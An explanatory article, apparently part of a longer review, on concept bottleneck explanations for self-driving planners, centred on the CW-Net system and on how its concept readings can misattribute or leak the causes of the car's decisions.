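A concept bottleneck model predicts the action from its scores for human-readable concepts, so a detail of the scene can affect the action only by changing one of those scores. *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023) applied this design to driving video, with the concept layer between the images and the predicted control commands.

Kenny and colleagues at MIT and the self-driving company Motional built a concept bottleneck into a planner on a real car. Their system, the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), produced the readings in the road tests with the pick-up zone and the traffic cone. *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

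The original planner had learned from 80 hours of expert driving. It takes a list of detected objects, proposes candidate paths and gives each a score for how closely it resembles human driving. The researchers replaced only the last layer, which computes the score, with two new ones:

1. A concept classifier computes a set of readings for each candidate path.
2. A new scoring layer computes the path's score from those readings alone.

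The car takes the path with the highest score. The classifier was trained on scenario labels such as "approaching stopped vehicle", and the scoring layer was trained to choose the same paths as the original planner. The rest of the network stayed frozen. In simulation, the new version performed within 1% of the old one on every measure.

The explanation is therefore part of the computation. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, contrasts this with natural-language explanations, which may be understandable but inaccurate. He writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking, and the system "can tell you what that concept was".

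That claim is too strong, because the display shows readings for the chosen path, while the choice depends on how the candidate paths compare. Suppose there are two candidates, each scored by its "approaching stopped vehicle" reading minus twice its "close to another vehicle" reading.

| Candidate path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
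| Keep speed | 0.7 | 0.9 | −1.1 |

Braking scores 1.3 points higher, and 1.2 of those points come from "close to another vehicle". The driver sees readings of 80% and 30% for the chosen path and would naturally attribute the braking to the stopped vehicle. To give the right explanation, the system would have to display how much each concept contributes to the difference between the paths, and it already has all the numbers needed to do so.

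The names may also describe the readings badly. On held-out data, the classifier detected 77% of the labelled concepts, but most of its detections were false alarms. Yet a scoring layer using only these readings drove as well as the original planner. Each reading is a continuous number, and the classifier trained together with the scoring layer, so the readings can carry information about distances and speeds not covered by their names. This effect, which researchers call concept leakage, would explain how such rough labels could support good driving, though the driving scores alone don't prove it. If a reading leaks, it is still true that the reading caused the braking, but the name on the display describes that cause poorly.

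The guarantee covers only the scoring layer. The concepts rank the candidate paths but don't help generate them, so they can't explain why the planner never proposed a path around an obstacle. They also can't explain what the car's other systems do. In tests with a cyclist, the car always stopped safely while the "close to cyclist" reading stayed below 1%. The researchers later found that the planner wasn't set up to receive information about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit the rider. A separate emergency system had applied the brakes.

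That test is also the best argument for the display. The safety driver noticed the low reading and began engaging self-driving mode at lower speeds, which was the right response to a planner that couldn't detect cyclists. A sentence generator trained on human reasons would probably have generated "the car is stopping for the cyclist."

In a follow-up survey, people watched recordings of the track tests and chose the most likely reason for the car's behaviour, before and after they saw the readings. The readings improved the answers of 8 of 9 Motional drivers and engineers and 27 of 30 members of the public. In a study of 100 people that used recordings from public roads in Las Vegas, the readings improved awareness of the situation when the car did something surprising. Tomov notes that the tests used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps, so they contained more surprises than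 tests of a finished product should.

In *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, Zewe (2026) reports that the method could help engineers find faults now and build appropriate trust among passengers in the longer term. Kenny and colleagues expect that it could also work with VLA models. That would be harder, because Kenny and colleagues' planner already receives a list of objects, whereas a VLA model must get everything from images. If a short list of concepts left out a fallen tree, the scoring layer would then get no information about the tree unless it leaked through another reading.

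### Guarantees and costs

The designs differ most in which links hold whatever the network has learned.

| Design | Guaranteed by construction | Only encouraged by training | Effect on driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio reward | no link between the stated cause and the path | text fits the scene and the path | path error about 4% higher than with a reward for accuracy alone |
| Text from a rule-based planner | each training text comes from the computation that chose the training path | the trained network plans from its text | error 45% lower with three cameras, measured against the planner's paths |
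| Fact check | every changed path breaks a stated fact | the facts are true | +2.4 points on navhard; in the stronger system, +0.3 there and −2.0 on navtest |
| CW-Net | path scores depend only on the concept readings | each reading means what its name suggests | less than 1% difference in simulation |

The designs can't be ranked by the last column, because they start from different planners and use different measures. CW-Net's small loss in driving performance, in particular, may depend on leakage. Restricting each reading to yes or no would make the names more trustworthy, but "close to another vehicle" would no longer distinguish a 2-metre gap from a 5-metre one, and the planner would probably drive worse.
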